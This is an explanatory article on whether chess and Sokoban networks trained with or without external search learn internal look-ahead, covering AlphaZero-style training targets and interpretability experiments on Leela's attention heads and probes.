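# Learned look-ahead inside networks trained with external search

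## Search outside a network and planning inside it

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source chess engine that combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network is a function with roughly a hundred million adjustable numbers. It takes a chess position as input and returns a probability for every legal move and a prediction of the game's result. The search procedure is hand-written and runs outside the network. It tries out sequences of moves from the current position, applies the network to the positions that come up, and picks a move based on the results. The design comes from DeepMind's AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero trained from random play to a level above the leading chess and shogi engines of the day. DeepMind's later program MuZero keeps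 the design but has to learn how its moves change the game.

In these programs the external search chooses the moves in play and produces the examples from which the network learns. If a hand-written search does the looking ahead, the network might remain a store of quick judgements. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) compared the network in a closely related training method to fast, automatic intuition and the tree search to slow reasoning, with each improving the other. But the network is trained to predict the conclusion of a search that looked several moves ahead, and it must do so before any search has run. It might do this with a large enough stock of patterns, or by calculating coming moves inside its own layers, which nobody programmed it to do.

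Leela's network plays chess well enough without external search to raise the question of whether it plans internally. Without search, it chooses a move in one forward pass, a single run from input to output through a fixed number of layers. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) puts its rating in this condition above 2600 on the online platform Lichess. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports lower ratings for bots run on Lichess, between 2099 and 2306 depending on the time control, which is still far above a casual player's level.

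### From a search to a training target

AlphaZero's training repeats one cycle many millions of times. Each cycle starts from a position in a game the program is playing against itself. One forward pass of the network gives a list of move probabilities, p, and a predicted result, v, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The part of the network that outputs p is the policy network and the part that outputs v is the value network; in Leela they share one body. The search uses p as its prior because p is available before any search.

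Then the external search begins. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) grows a tree whose root is the current position and whose branches are moves. Each simulation walks down from the root, and at every position on the way it takes the move with the highest score. In Leela's version, which Sandmann and colleagues set out, the score of a move a is

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √ΣN / (1 + N(a))

Here N(a) is the number of visits to the move so far, ΣN the total for all moves in that position, Q(a) the average value of the positions examined below the move, P(a) its prior probability, and c a weight that grows slowly with the number of visits. A move with a high prior gets early visits. As its visits increase, the bonus on the right shrinks and the choice comes to depend on the average value. When the walk reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the value is passed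 back up the path, changing sign at each turn because what is good for one player is bad for the other. Silver and colleagues ran 800 simulations for every search in training. They also mixed random noise into the prior at the root, so that a move with a very low prior could still be visited.

When the search stops, the visit counts at the root become the policy network's target:

π(a) = N(a) / ΣN

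The program draws its next move at random in proportion to the same counts, and a new search begins from the new position. At the end of the game the rules fix a result z of −1, 0 or +1, and every position in the game receives that result as the target for its value. Training then adjusts the network's parameters to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a)

plus a small penalty on large parameters. The squared term concerns the predicted result. The sum is the cross-entropy between the search's distribution over moves and the network's, and it is the term through which the search's findings enter the policy network. The next games use the adjusted network, whose better priors and values make for better searches and so for better targets.

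Suppose that a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, and that the prior gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. After 800 visits the counts are 80, 120 and 600, so the target is 0.10, 0.15 and 0.75, which reverses the network's ranking. With c set to 1, the scoring rule's bonus at the end of the search is about 0.21 for A and less than 0.01 for C. If the search is still choosing C at that point, C's average value must exceed A's by at least 0.2 on the scale from −1 to +1. Perhaps A looked natural but the opponent has a strong reply three moves later. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) gives this sort of correction as the reason for searching at all.

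The cross-entropy loss for this position is

0.10 × 0.51 + 0.15 × 1.20 + 0.75 × 2.30 ≈ 1.96

where the second number in each product is −ln p for the move. The loss cannot fall to zero. Its minimum, when the network's probabilities equal the target exactly, is about 0.73, the entropy of the target itself, so that training can remove at most 1.23. The direction of the correction is easy to state as well. For each move the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's raw score is p − π, which comes to +0.50 for A, +0.15 for B and −0.65 for C. A training step thus lowers the raw scores of A and B and raises that of C. Had the search merely repeated the prior, with counts of 480, 240 and 80, the loss would have stood at 0.90 and every derivative at zero. The network would have learned nothing about its choice of move from that search.

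Some systems sharpen the target by raising each count to the power 1/τ before dividing, as in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026). With τ = 0.5, C's share in the example would rise from 0.75 to about 0.95. As τ approaches 0, the target becomes the most visited move alone. Anthony and colleagues compared that hard target with the full distribution of visits in the board game Hex, on a 9 × 9 board. The two networks predicted the search's chosen move about equally badly, with errors of 47.0% and 47.7%, but the one trained on the full distribution was about 50 Elo points stronger, equivalent to scoring about 57% in games between them. Their explanation is that visit counts reflect how serious a mistake is, so confusing two nearly equal moves adds little to the loss.

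Sandmann and colleagues reran Leela's training search on chess puzzles and compared its visit counts with the network's output. On 23,601 puzzles that the network solves, the search stopped after a median of 809 visits and placed an average of 95.3% of them on the solution, and the cross-entropy was 0.523. On another 8,648 puzzles, the solution appears in an intermediate layer of the network but disappears from the final output. The search put 93.1% of its visits on the solution to these puzzles, but the cross-entropy was 2.223. With visits this concentrated, the minimum possible cross-entropy is low, so most of that loss comes from disagreement between the network and the search.

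### What the training leaves open

A network lowers this loss by predicting the result of a search, and the loss doesn't depend on how it makes the prediction. In the Hex experiments of Anthony and colleagues, after more rounds of training, the network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned to imitate, although that search ran 10,000 simulations per move and the network ran none. The network may have learned the search procedure. It could also have matched the search by pattern recognition alone, because the search was crude, judging positions by playing them out with random moves, and the network had averaged over several hundred thousand of its decisions.

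General arguments do not settle whether the network plans or relies on heuristics either. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers (15 in the most-studied Leela network), so it cannot imitate 800 simulations run one after another. Jenner and colleagues mention earlier evidence that networks of this type tend to add up the results of many shallow computations, which is consistent with the network using a large collection of heuristics. But in some chess positions, moving one pawn by one square changes the best move, and a heuristic that responds to the general look of a position will tend to miss the difference.

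The Leela network in these studies was trained differently from AlphaZero's. In the cycle described above, the network guides the searches from which it learns. According to Jenner and colleagues, this Leela network instead learned by supervised learning on a ready-made set of MCTS games that an earlier model had produced. Its developers have continued to train this way. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a newer network trained on a fixed set of games from an older run that searched 600 positions per move, with no loss of quality in initial tests. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, likewise trained on distributions of moves from an engine's self-play. The objective is much the same as AlphaZero's, since the targets still come from search, but the studied network never guided that search, so it acquired any foresight it has by imitating another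 system's search results.

### Look-ahead, plans and internal search

"Planning" covers several abilities that a network might have separately. A chess puzzle from Jenner and colleagues helps distinguish them. White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook delivers checkmate on h4. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, so the rook's move is the third. A network could assign the knight sacrifice a high probability because similar positions in its training data were paired with similar sacrifices. In that case, the network need not represent the rook move at all.

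Look-ahead requires more, because the network must choose its present action with the help of internal representations of later ones. The network's activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next, would have to represent the rook's arrival on h4, and the probability of the knight move would have to depend on that representation. A single line of play is enough for look-ahead. A plan is a represented sequence of the agent's own future actions, here the knight move followed by the rook move. Internal search is a stronger claim than either, since it means that the network generates several possible plans, evaluates them and selects one. The network would have to represent an alternative to the knight sacrifice, along with what follows from that alternative, and choose by comparing the two. Jenner and colleagues report look-ahead in Leela along a single line and state that they did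 not test for such a comparison.

The fullest attempts to define plans and search come from work on a different kind of system, a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily make a level unsolvable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) define a plan as just a sequence of future actions. They call a plan causally represented if a simple model, such as a logistic regression, can extract the later actions from the network's present state with reasonable accuracy, and if changing that state changes the actions to match. They define search as generating multiple complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes, and selecting the plan with the highest value. They make these distinctions partly because of their interest in mesa-optimizers, trained systems that themselves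 search for actions that do well by some internal objective.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. Older definitions in the field also required an explicit model of the environment, but Bush and colleagues accept any means of predicting consequences.

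Bush and colleagues require evaluation for planning, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues require it only for search. An agent that always represented exactly one plan and carried it out without assessing it would have a causally represented plan by Taufeeque and colleagues' definition, but Bush and colleagues would not call this planning. An agent that formed one plan, detected a fault in it and repaired it would be planning for Bush and colleagues, but not searching for Taufeeque and colleagues, because it never compared two plans. This partly explains why the groups describe closely similar Sokoban networks so differently. Bush and colleagues see a resemblance to a search that works forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at once, while Taufeeque and colleagues conclude, with low confidence, that the network does not search. Taufeeque and colleagues' stricter definition of search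 is more useful for comparing a network with the external search that trained it, since MCTS generates alternatives and chooses between them by value.

### Reading and altering activations

Researchers can't tell from a network's moves whether it has any of these abilities, because a heuristic could always have produced the same moves. They therefore examine the network's internals, mainly with probes, activation patching and ablation.

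A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from a network's activations. A linear probe learns a vector for each possible answer and scores the answer by taking the dot product of that vector with the activations. The smallest probes of Bush and colleagues read 32 numbers belonging to one square of the Sokoban board and choose among five answers, for example whether the next box to leave this square will go up, down, left or right, or whether none ever will. Such a probe has only 160 parameters and can hardly solve a puzzle itself, so when it succeeds, the network must have already computed most of the answer. Some future actions are easy to guess from the position, however, so a probe's accuracy is evidence only to the extent that it exceeds that of a control. As controls, Bush and colleagues trained the same probes on the agent's raw input, a symbolic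 encoding of what stands on each square, and Jenner and colleagues trained theirs on a copy of Leela with random parameters.

Even a wide margin shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. In the Sokoban network, Taufeeque and colleagues could read the agent's future path with an F1 score of 72.3 (a measure out of 100 that penalises both misses and false alarms), but when they edited the activations that the probe relied on, the agent's action changed accordingly in only 7.1% of cases. A probe for the future directions of the boxes scored 86.4, and edits to that representation worked 49.3% of the time. The two representations look fairly similar if judged by the probes alone. A failed probe proves even less, because the information may be in a form that a linear classifier cannot read, or the researchers may have looked for the wrong thing. Taufeeque and colleagues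 found no representation of the value of each plan, but they acknowledge that the network might be searching with some other measure of how good a plan is.

Activation patching tests whether a network's output depends on a particular activation. Jenner and colleagues run Leela on a puzzle and on a corrupted copy that differs in one detail, such as an added or missing piece. They then rerun the original puzzle, replacing one activation with its value from the corrupted run, and measure how far the log odds of the correct move fall. The log odds of a move with probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), so a fall of 1.5 takes a move from 50% to about 18%, or from 90% to about 67%. A large fall means that the replaced activation carried information about the changed detail and that the network's choice depended on that information.

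The usefulness of patching depends heavily on the choice of corruption. Removing a queen would change nearly every activation and reveal little. Jenner and colleagues generated many small changes and kept the ones that overturned Leela's preferred move but hardly affected a smaller, weaker version of the network. They reasoned that shallow heuristics, which the weaker network presumably shares, would miss these changes. Patching cannot identify what information an activation encodes. If the activation on h4 proves important, it may encode the rook's future arrival there, or it may encode that h4 is a weak spot in Black's position, which a heuristic could detect without any look-ahead.

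Ablation sets a component to zero and measures how much worse the network performs. It can be very specific. Leela's network is a transformer, in which attention heads move information between positions in the input, here the 64 squares of the board. By zeroing one entry in one head, Jenner and colleagues could cut the flow of information from one chosen square to another and leave everything else in place. But a component may never be zero in normal operation, so a drop in performance could reflect general damage. The usual safeguard is to make comparable cuts elsewhere. Jenner and colleagues made them at random squares and in heads tied to other types of piece, with little effect. An ablation that does no harm is ambiguous, because another component may carry the same information.

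The edits in the Sokoban studies combine a probe with an intervention. Bush and colleagues add the probe's vector for some answer, such as "a box leaves this square to the left", to the activations at that square, and check whether the agent then acts that way. Taufeeque and colleagues shift the activations along the probe's vector only as far as needed to bring its score to at least a chosen level. An agent that follows the edited plan meets both conditions for a causally represented plan, which neither a probe nor an ablation can establish alone. The result doesn't show whether the agent evaluates plans, because an agent that blindly carried out whatever its activations contained would also pass this test.

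### Three ways of training

Leela, MuZero and the Sokoban agent differ in what their designers supplied and in what the networks had to learn.

| | Leela | MuZero | Sokoban agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of the game | Supplied to the search | Not supplied to the search; the network learns a model | Not supplied |
| External search in training | MCTS, guided by an earlier network | MCTS over the learned model | None |
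| Source of the training signal | Visit counts and game results | Visit counts, results and rewards | Rewards alone |
| External search in play | MCTS, left out when researchers study the network | MCTS over the learned model | None |

In Leela, as in AlphaZero, the search uses the rules of the game to generate the position after each move and to recognise the end of a game. The network receives no transition model, which would predict the state that follows from an action. If it looks ahead, it has to represent the effects of moves itself. Sandmann and colleagues note that the input for each square includes a list of the squares that some piece could reach from it in one move on any board, so the input supplies part of the geometry of chess.

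MuZero's search runs without access to the rules of the game. MCTS instead uses predictions from a separate component of the network, the dynamics function, which learns to predict what follows from an action. MuZero therefore contains a transition model by design, but it is open to doubt how accurate that model is and whether it gives the policy network any look-ahead before the search begins.

The Sokoban agent was trained without rules or search, by model-free reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network by reward without an explicit transition model. In the version that Taufeeque and colleagues trained, the agent loses 0.1 points for each step, gains 1 for putting a box on a target, loses 1 for removing it, and gains 10 for finishing the level. If look-ahead appeared only in Leela, the natural explanation would be that the network had learned to imitate a search. The Sokoban agent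 had no search to imitate, so any planning in it must come from the demands of the puzzle or the design of the network.

The comparison is loose because the systems were not designed as a controlled experiment. Sokoban, unlike chess, has no opponent. The Sokoban network of Taufeeque and colleagues has 1.29 million parameters, just over a hundredth of Leela's. The two networks also differ in how long they can compute. Leela's network passes each position through its 15 layers and starts afresh on the next one. The Sokoban network is recurrent. It runs three layers three times for each action and carries its internal state forward to the next. Researchers can also give it thinking steps, in which it receives the same observation repeatedly before it acts, to see whether more computation improves its plan.

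## How the Leela chess network represents its own future moves

Any look-ahead in Leela's network has to happen in a single pass through its 15 layers. Jenner and colleagues found evidence that the network does some look-ahead. They switched off the external search and gave the network positions where the right move makes sense only because of a later one.

The running example is a puzzle in which White sacrifices a knight on g6 and then mates with the rook on h4. Black's king is on h8, with a pawn in front of it on h7. The knight gives check, and Black's only reply is to take it with the h-pawn. This opens the h-file for the rook, which moves from d4 to h4.

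### A vector for every square

Jenner and colleagues chose the strongest network that Leela's developers officially supported when the project began. It is a transformer with 109 million parameters, about as many as the smallest version of GPT-2. Language models such as GPT-2 are also transformers, and they keep a vector of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Leela's tokens are the 64 squares of the board, each with a vector of 768 numbers. Each layer updates all 64 vectors in two stages. First, the attention heads, 24 in every layer and 360 in all, copy information between squares. Then a small feed-forward network processes each square separately. In most transformers this network is four times as wide as the vectors, but here its width is only 1,024, so attention does an unusually large share of the computation.

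The input for each square records which piece, if any, stands there, along with castling rights and the geometry of piece moves. It labels pieces as the player's or the opponent's instead of White's or Black's, and it turns the board so that the player to move is always on the same side, so the network doesn't have to learn everything separately for each colour. The original network also took in the past eight positions. Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned it to work without this history because they wanted to alter positions freely, and inventing a suitable history for each altered board would have been awkward. The fine-tuned version matched the original in solving puzzles and in games between the two.

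The network represents a move as a pair of squares, the source where the piece stands and the target where it lands. After the last layer, one small network turns each square's vector into a "source" vector, and another turns it into a "target" vector. The raw score of a move is the dot product of the source square's source vector and the target square's target vector. Illegal moves get a score of minus infinity, and a softmax (which exponentiates each score and divides by the total) converts the rest to probabilities. The raw score of the knight sacrifice therefore depends only on the final vectors of two squares, the one the knight leaves and g6.

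Jenner and colleagues guessed that something similar might hold earlier in the network for future moves. If so, information about the rook's mating move would be stored on the rook's squares, d4 or h4, long before the rook is due to move. They needed some guess about where to look, because the vectors for all squares after all layers contain more than 700,000 numbers for one position. In the online post presenting the paper, Jenner recalls that they had first planned something more ambitious, training probes for entire future positions. But a linear probe's success depends heavily on how the future board is encoded, and it was unclear which board to look for when several were plausible.

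### Puzzles that a weak network fails

Jenner and colleagues wanted positions that would be hard to solve without looking ahead. They don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and even strong human players judge many positions without calculating. They started with 900,000 puzzles that Lichess generated automatically from human games. Each puzzle has a single winning move and comes with its principal variation, the best line for both sides, which is at least three moves long in this set.

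The first results on such puzzles were promising but noisy, and the effects were often small. Jenner puts this down to the many puzzles that are easy to solve by pattern matching. The results became much cleaner when the team used a far weaker network as a filter. This network, Little Demon 2, has 390,000 parameters, less than 0.4% of Leela's. A puzzle stayed in the dataset only under these conditions:

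- Little Demon 2 gives no more than 10% probability to any of the player's own moves in the principal variation.
- Leela gives at least 50% to every one of those moves.
- Little Demon 2 gives at least 50% to the opponent's first reply.

In the example, the knight move and the later rook move must each be hard for the weak network to find from the position where it is played, while the pawn capture between them must be easy. The capture has to be easy because if Black had two good answers to the sacrifice, White's next move would depend on Black's choice, and the experimenters would have no single 3rd move to look for inside the network. Lichess also publishes difficulty ratings, but these reflect what is hard for human players, which may differ from what is hard for a network.

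About 22,500 puzzles passed, 2.5% of the original set. The cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, because the team set them by checking whether a few puzzles seemed interesting. The team did not tune them on the results of later experiments. The 23,601 solved puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues used were selected by the same criteria.

This strict selection limits what the results can establish. The dataset contains only puzzles that Leela solves, because in a failed puzzle nobody knows which of the many wrong lines the network might be representing. The experiments therefore can't show whether a wrong answer comes from missing look-ahead or from something else. In some puzzles, for example, the network reaches the solution in its middle layers and then loses it. The dataset also leaves out ordinary positions, where much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions that add up over a game. In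 the comments under the post, Jenner reports that the mechanisms are much less common in random positions, though this is an impression rather than a measurement.

The filter also favoured puzzles with sacrifices, because a weak network rarely finds them. In 83% of the chosen puzzles the 1st and 2nd moves have the same target square, compared with 47% in the original set. The example is typical, as the knight lands on g6 and the pawn captures it there. All the effects described below are generally weaker in the other 17% of puzzles, and Jenner and colleagues suggest that some of the components they found may specialise in sacrifices.

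### Changing one detail of the board

Jenner and colleagues used a program to choose corrupted boards for activation patching. For each puzzle, the program tries every way of adding one pawn of either colour to an empty square, removing one pawn, or moving one other piece to an empty square. After it discards illegal positions, a few hundred candidates usually remain.

A candidate change to the position must push Leela's probability for the correct move below 10%, because otherwise patching would reveal nothing. It also must not lower the weak network's log odds for that move by more than 0.2, which would take a probability of 10% to about 8%. This rule removes crude changes, such as an enemy pawn that attacks the square where the piece will land. The program also drops any candidate that raises Leela's estimate of the player's prospects (the probability of winning minus that of losing) by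 more than 0.1. Such a change might make the old best move inferior just because it creates a better one, such as capturing the opponent's queen. From the remaining candidates, the program chooses the one that least changes the weak network's whole distribution over moves.

For the knight sacrifice, the procedure selected a change to h6, a square on the h-file between h4 and Black's king. The square is empty in the original puzzle, so the rook can give check through it, but any piece placed there would block the check. The knight can still move to g6 and the pawn can still take it, so the position looks much the same, but the rook no longer gives mate and the sacrifice no longer works.

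### The square where the rook will land

Jenner and colleagues then patched the vector of one square at a time, after each layer in turn (numbered 0 to 14). In the example, the network's output is sensitive to patching h6 in the early layers, h4 in the middle layers, and g6 in the late layers. The effects at h6 and g6 are predictable from the setup. The two inputs differ only at h6, so every later difference must start there, and the network computes the score of the knight move partly from g6. But h4 is empty in both versions of the puzzle, and the network does not use its final vector to score the knight move. The square's only obvious connection with the decision is that the rook will land there two moves later.

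The same pattern appears in the averages over the whole dataset. Patching the target square of the 3rd move after layer 10 lowers the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, with an uncertainty of 0.04, which is enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 13%. For comparison, the researchers took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares that are neither the altered square nor the target of the 1st or 3rd move. These maxima averaged 0.55, which would reduce 50% only to about 37%. The effect of the 3rd move's target square is much larger even though the comparison favours the other squares, since the strongest of the 61 is picked in each puzzle after their effects are known.

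In episode *38.3* of the AI X-risk Research Podcast (Filan, 2024), Jenner said this comparison makes it unlikely that the square matters only because it is generally important. If the network were just sensitive to weak points in the opponent's position, it would often be most sensitive to some other square. The argument is partly convincing, but the square where a combination ends is also likely to be the weakest point in the opponent's position.

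The effects also vary a good deal between puzzles, which the averages do not show. Jenner said in the same interview that a small intervention often lowers the top move's probability from 50% or 60% to about 10%, but that some puzzles show no effect, even after the filtering. He had looked at a number of these by hand and thought he could explain many of them away, but acknowledged that this might not convince a reader.

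Jenner and colleagues found that the squares of the 2nd move, the opponent's reply, had no comparable importance, even though a player calculating the line has to see the pawn take the knight before the rook can give mate. They checked that the overlap between the 1st and 2nd targets does not explain this. One possible reason they give is that the reply in these puzzles is usually obvious, by construction. Another is that suppressing the reply would not necessarily hurt the 1st move, because a sacrifice looks no worse if the opponent's best answer is missing. Their post also mentions an attention head that seems to respond to the opponent's likely moves, but they did not study it systematically. The patching results therefore support a representation of the player's own next turn but provide little evidence about whether the network represents the reply. The source square of the 3rd move,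 d4 in the example, also matters less than the target, and the researchers don't know why.

### A head that connects h4 with g6

Information on h4 can affect the choice of the knight move only if an attention head moves it to one of the squares from which the network scores that move. Each head computes a 64 × 64 table of weights, one for every ordered pair of squares. The square that receives information is the query, and the square that supplies it is the key. A large weight for the query g6 and the key h4 means that the head copies a lot from h4 to g6. Most transformers compute these weights only from the vectors of the two squares. Leela's network adds a term from smolgen, a small network that takes in the entire board, and the experiments use the combined weights.

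Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of the 360 heads in turn. L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had a much larger average effect than any other. Among its attention weights, the entry with the 1st move's target as query and the 3rd move's target as key was often large, and in 29.8% of puzzles it was the largest of all 4,096. In the example, this entry carries information from h4, the 3rd move's target, to g6, the 1st move's target. The researchers call this moving information backward in time.

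To test this idea, the researchers set that one attention weight to zero and left the rest of the network unchanged. In just over a tenth of the puzzles, the correct move's log odds then fell by more than 1.5. Zeroing the other 4,095 weights in the same head together had a much smaller effect. It is striking that a single weight can matter this much, since the network computes about 1.5 million of them for every position.

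The timing is also consistent with L12H12 copying information from h4, the 3rd move's target, to g6, the 1st move's target. The 3rd move's target is important after layers 10 and 11, while the 1st move's target dominates after layer 12. If the head copies the information in layer 12, h4 should stop mattering at about that point, because the information is now at g6.

Zeroing the entry causes a fall of at least 1.5 in only somewhat more than a tenth of the puzzles. The entry matters less in the rest, and Jenner and colleagues expect that other heads also carry information backward. In the 17% of puzzles where the 1st and 2nd moves have different targets, zeroing the other 4,095 entries does more damage than zeroing this one, unlike in the full set. The head may do a different job in those positions. The researchers also considered whether the entry's real destination might be the 2nd move's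 target, which in the example is also g6. In puzzles where the 1st and 2nd moves' targets differ, they cut the link from the 3rd move's target to the 2nd move's target, and the effect was smaller still.

The researchers repeated their measurements on the value network, using the log odds of a win instead of the log odds of the correct move, and got similar results. Disabling L12H12 lowers the log odds of a win by 0.49. The only new finding was that L14H3, a head in the last layer, matters a great deal to the predicted result, though it did not stand out for the choice of move.

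### Heads that follow the moves of a piece

To recommend the sacrifice, the network has to represent both that the rook can reach h4 and what the rook would do there. Jenner and colleagues found a set of attention heads that could help with this. In each of these heads, the large attention weights connect squares that a particular piece could travel between, so a "knight head" moves information mainly between squares a knight's move apart. By inspecting the weights in random positions, they identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, which are spread fairly evenly over the layers and together make up more than a fifth of all the heads in the network. They found at most a handful of queen heads, and suspect that the rook and bishop heads together cover the queen's moves.

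Such heads have many uses in the current position, such as detecting which pieces are under attack. The hypothesis was that the network also uses them for pieces on squares they have not yet reached. No rook is on h4 when White is considering the knight move. If the rook heads still carry important information out of h4, a natural explanation is that the network is computing the effects of a rook that will be there later.

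In each head that matches the piece making the 3rd move, the researchers therefore zeroed all entries that carry information out of that move's target square, except the one that links back to the square the piece comes from. In the example, they would cut everything the 29 rook heads carry out of h4, except to d4. The network could then still register that a rook can go from d4 to h4, but not what the rook would attack from there.

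The mating puzzle only illustrates the procedure, because its line ends with the 3rd move. Jenner and colleagues measured the effect only on puzzles with a longer principal variation, so that the 3rd move would have consequences left to analyse. In 60% of these, the log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5. Control cuts in heads for other types of piece and at random squares had little effect.

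Sixty per cent is much more than the tenth of puzzles in which the single entry of L12H12 mattered as much, but the two interventions differ greatly in size. Cutting h4 off in 29 rook heads removes 63 entries from each, or 1,827 in all, and these are spread throughout the network instead of confined to one layer. The controls are stronger evidence than the raw figure. If the square were merely busy, it should not have mattered so much whether the affected heads belonged to the piece about to land there. The network's choice depends on connections specific to both where a piece will land and what type it is, two moves before it arrives. A detailed enough stock of tactical patterns might produce the same dependence, as a commenter on the post argued using this puzzle.

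These piece-specific heads do not fully explain how Leela looks ahead. They probably also serve many simpler purposes, and many of the heads involved in look-ahead may not specialise in any piece. The analysis excludes kings because the dataset contains few king moves, and pawns because they capture and advance in different ways, which seems to involve separate heads.

### Reading the 3rd move from the activations

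A probe can test more directly whether the information on the 3rd move's target is about the 3rd move. Jenner and colleagues modelled theirs on L12H12. Apart from the smolgen term, an attention head scores a pair of squares by multiplying their two vectors together through learned matrices, and the probe does the same. Write h(y) for the vector of square y after some layer, t₁ for the target of the 1st move and t₃ for the target of the 3rd. The probe's prediction is

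Pr(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax over y of [ h(y)ᵀ Uᵀ V h(t₁) + c ]

U and V are learned matrices with 32 rows and 768 columns, and c is a learned bias. In the example, V reduces the vector of g6 to 32 numbers, U does the same for each of the 64 squares, and the dot product of the two short vectors is that square's score. The softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities, and the probe succeeds if h4 has the highest one. The probe is called bilinear because the score is linear in each of the two vectors. The probe receives t₁ as an input because the 1st move can be read from the network's output.

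A second probe of the same form finds the source of the 3rd move, s₃, once the target is known:

Pr(s₃ = y | t₃) = softmax over y of [ h(y)ᵀ U′ᵀ V′ h(t₃) + c′ ]

In the example, the second probe should start from h4 and pick out d4. The researchers trained the two probes separately. The second probe received the true target during training, but in the test it received the first probe's prediction. They trained a new probe for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the other 30%.

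The accuracy for the target square mostly rises from layer to layer and peaks at 92% after layer 12. On a copy of Leela with random parameters, the same kind of probe reached 15%. Random guessing among 64 squares would succeed less than 2% of the time, so even the random network preserves some information about the position that a probe can use. The random-network control is needed because U and V together have 49,152 trainable parameters, about three times the number of puzzles available for training. Using their own reconstruction of the dataset, Sandmann and colleagues found a 90% accuracy rather than 92%.

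The 92% accuracy is possible because the dataset contains only solved puzzles in which the opponent's reply is nearly forced and one continuation is clearly best. In an ordinary position there may be no single 3rd move to predict. A network with random parameters is also a lenient control. It rules out the possibility that the probe works out the move without any help from what the network learned. But a trained network contains many useful facts about a position, such as which squares are poorly defended, and a probe might infer the coming move from those facts even if the network itself never did. Jenner similarly told Filan that with the probe alone he would be worried about any claim about the mechanism, whereas the interventions are more robust but less obviously about look-ahead.

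An edit like those that succeeded in the Sokoban studies would connect the two kinds of evidence, and Jenner's team tried a simple version. Subtracting the probe's direction from Leela's activations often made it play worse, but random changes had similarly large effects, so the result was uninformative. They had no case in which adding a vector from the probe made the network choose a different, predictable move. This work therefore hasn't shown a causally represented plan in Leela, as Taufeeque and colleagues define it. The evidence for look-ahead is good, but it comes from experiments that disrupt the mechanism in specific places rather than steer it.

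### The unknown algorithm

Jenner explained to Filan that at least two different calculations would fit these findings. The network might start from the attractive rook move, detect that mate on h4 would be possible if the h-file were open, and so favour the knight move that opens it. Or it might start from the moves available now, compute a good follow-up to each, and use those follow-ups to evaluate the current moves. In both cases, h4 would hold important information, L12H12 would carry it to g6, and a probe could read the rook move.

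Leela's look-ahead counts as internal search only if the network compares alternative lines of play. Jenner and colleagues describe in their post how it could look ahead without doing so. The network might examine one promising line and, if it turns out badly, fall back on a safe move chosen by heuristics. Jenner strongly suspects that Leela does sometimes compare lines, partly because of an unpublished test on a few puzzles with two routes to mate. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) has since extended the analysis to alternative lines and to moves further ahead.

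The original experiments followed only the best line, and only through part of the network. In layer 12, they traced information about the rook move as it passed from square h4 to square g6, where it helps raise the score of the sacrifice. Jenner and colleagues did not work out how the earlier layers establish that the rook should go to h4.

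## Whether the chess network calculates or recognises patterns

In the knight-sacrifice puzzle, Leela's network uses information stored on h4, where the rook will land two moves later. The network could have produced this information by working through the coming moves, or it could have learned a pattern in which a usable square on the h-file is one of the conditions for sacrificing on g6. A network that calculates should be able to follow longer lines, compare one line with another, and handle positions unlike those in its training data. Cruz tested the first two abilities on the same network, with the same kinds of patching, probes and ablations.

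### Five and seven moves ahead

Cruz sorts puzzles by the squares where the moves land, numbering the squares in the order they first appear. The knight sacrifice is type 112, because the knight lands on g6 (square 1), the pawn captures it there (square 1 again), and the rook goes to h4 (square 2). In type 123, all three moves land on different squares. In type 11223, the opponent captures one piece on square 1 and another on square 2, and the 5th move goes to square 3. The notation omits the pieces' starting squares because patching those had no significant effect.

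The types differ a good deal. How much the network depends on the target of the 5th move varies with the pattern of the last three moves, written here with letters:

| Last three targets | What happens | Effect of patching square C | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAC | The opponent captures on A, and the player continues on C | Strong | 11223 |
| ABC | The opponent replies on another square | Moderate | 11234 |
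| ACC | The opponent moves to C, and the player captures there | Weak | 11233 |

Cruz found the same order for the 3rd move, and partly for the 7th. The effects of the 7th move were small, and Cruz places it near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

In puzzles of type 1123456, the probes also become less accurate with each later turn of the player, and for the 7th move they are only slightly more accurate than probes on a network with random parameters. Some of this decline may come from the data. Cruz had only about 2,200 seven-move puzzles, and selected them for Leela's confidence in the first three moves, not the later ones. If the network favours a 7th move other than the one in the principal variation, the probe will count as wrong even where the network represents a continuation.

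In puzzles of type 12345, the probes recovered both the player's moves and the opponent's replies with high accuracy, although they recovered the 4th move less accurately than the 5th. As in the original experiments, patching gave little sign of the replies, so the network apparently encodes them but uses them less directly, if at all.

### The same heads at different turns

L12H12, the attention head that carries information from the 3rd move's target to the 1st move's target, also works on later moves. In type 11223 it carries information from the 5th move's target to the targets of both the 1st and 3rd moves. Cruz hypothesises that the head responds to the AAC pattern, and less strongly to ABC, wherever the pattern occurs in the line. If the pattern occurs twice, the later occurrence often takes precedence.

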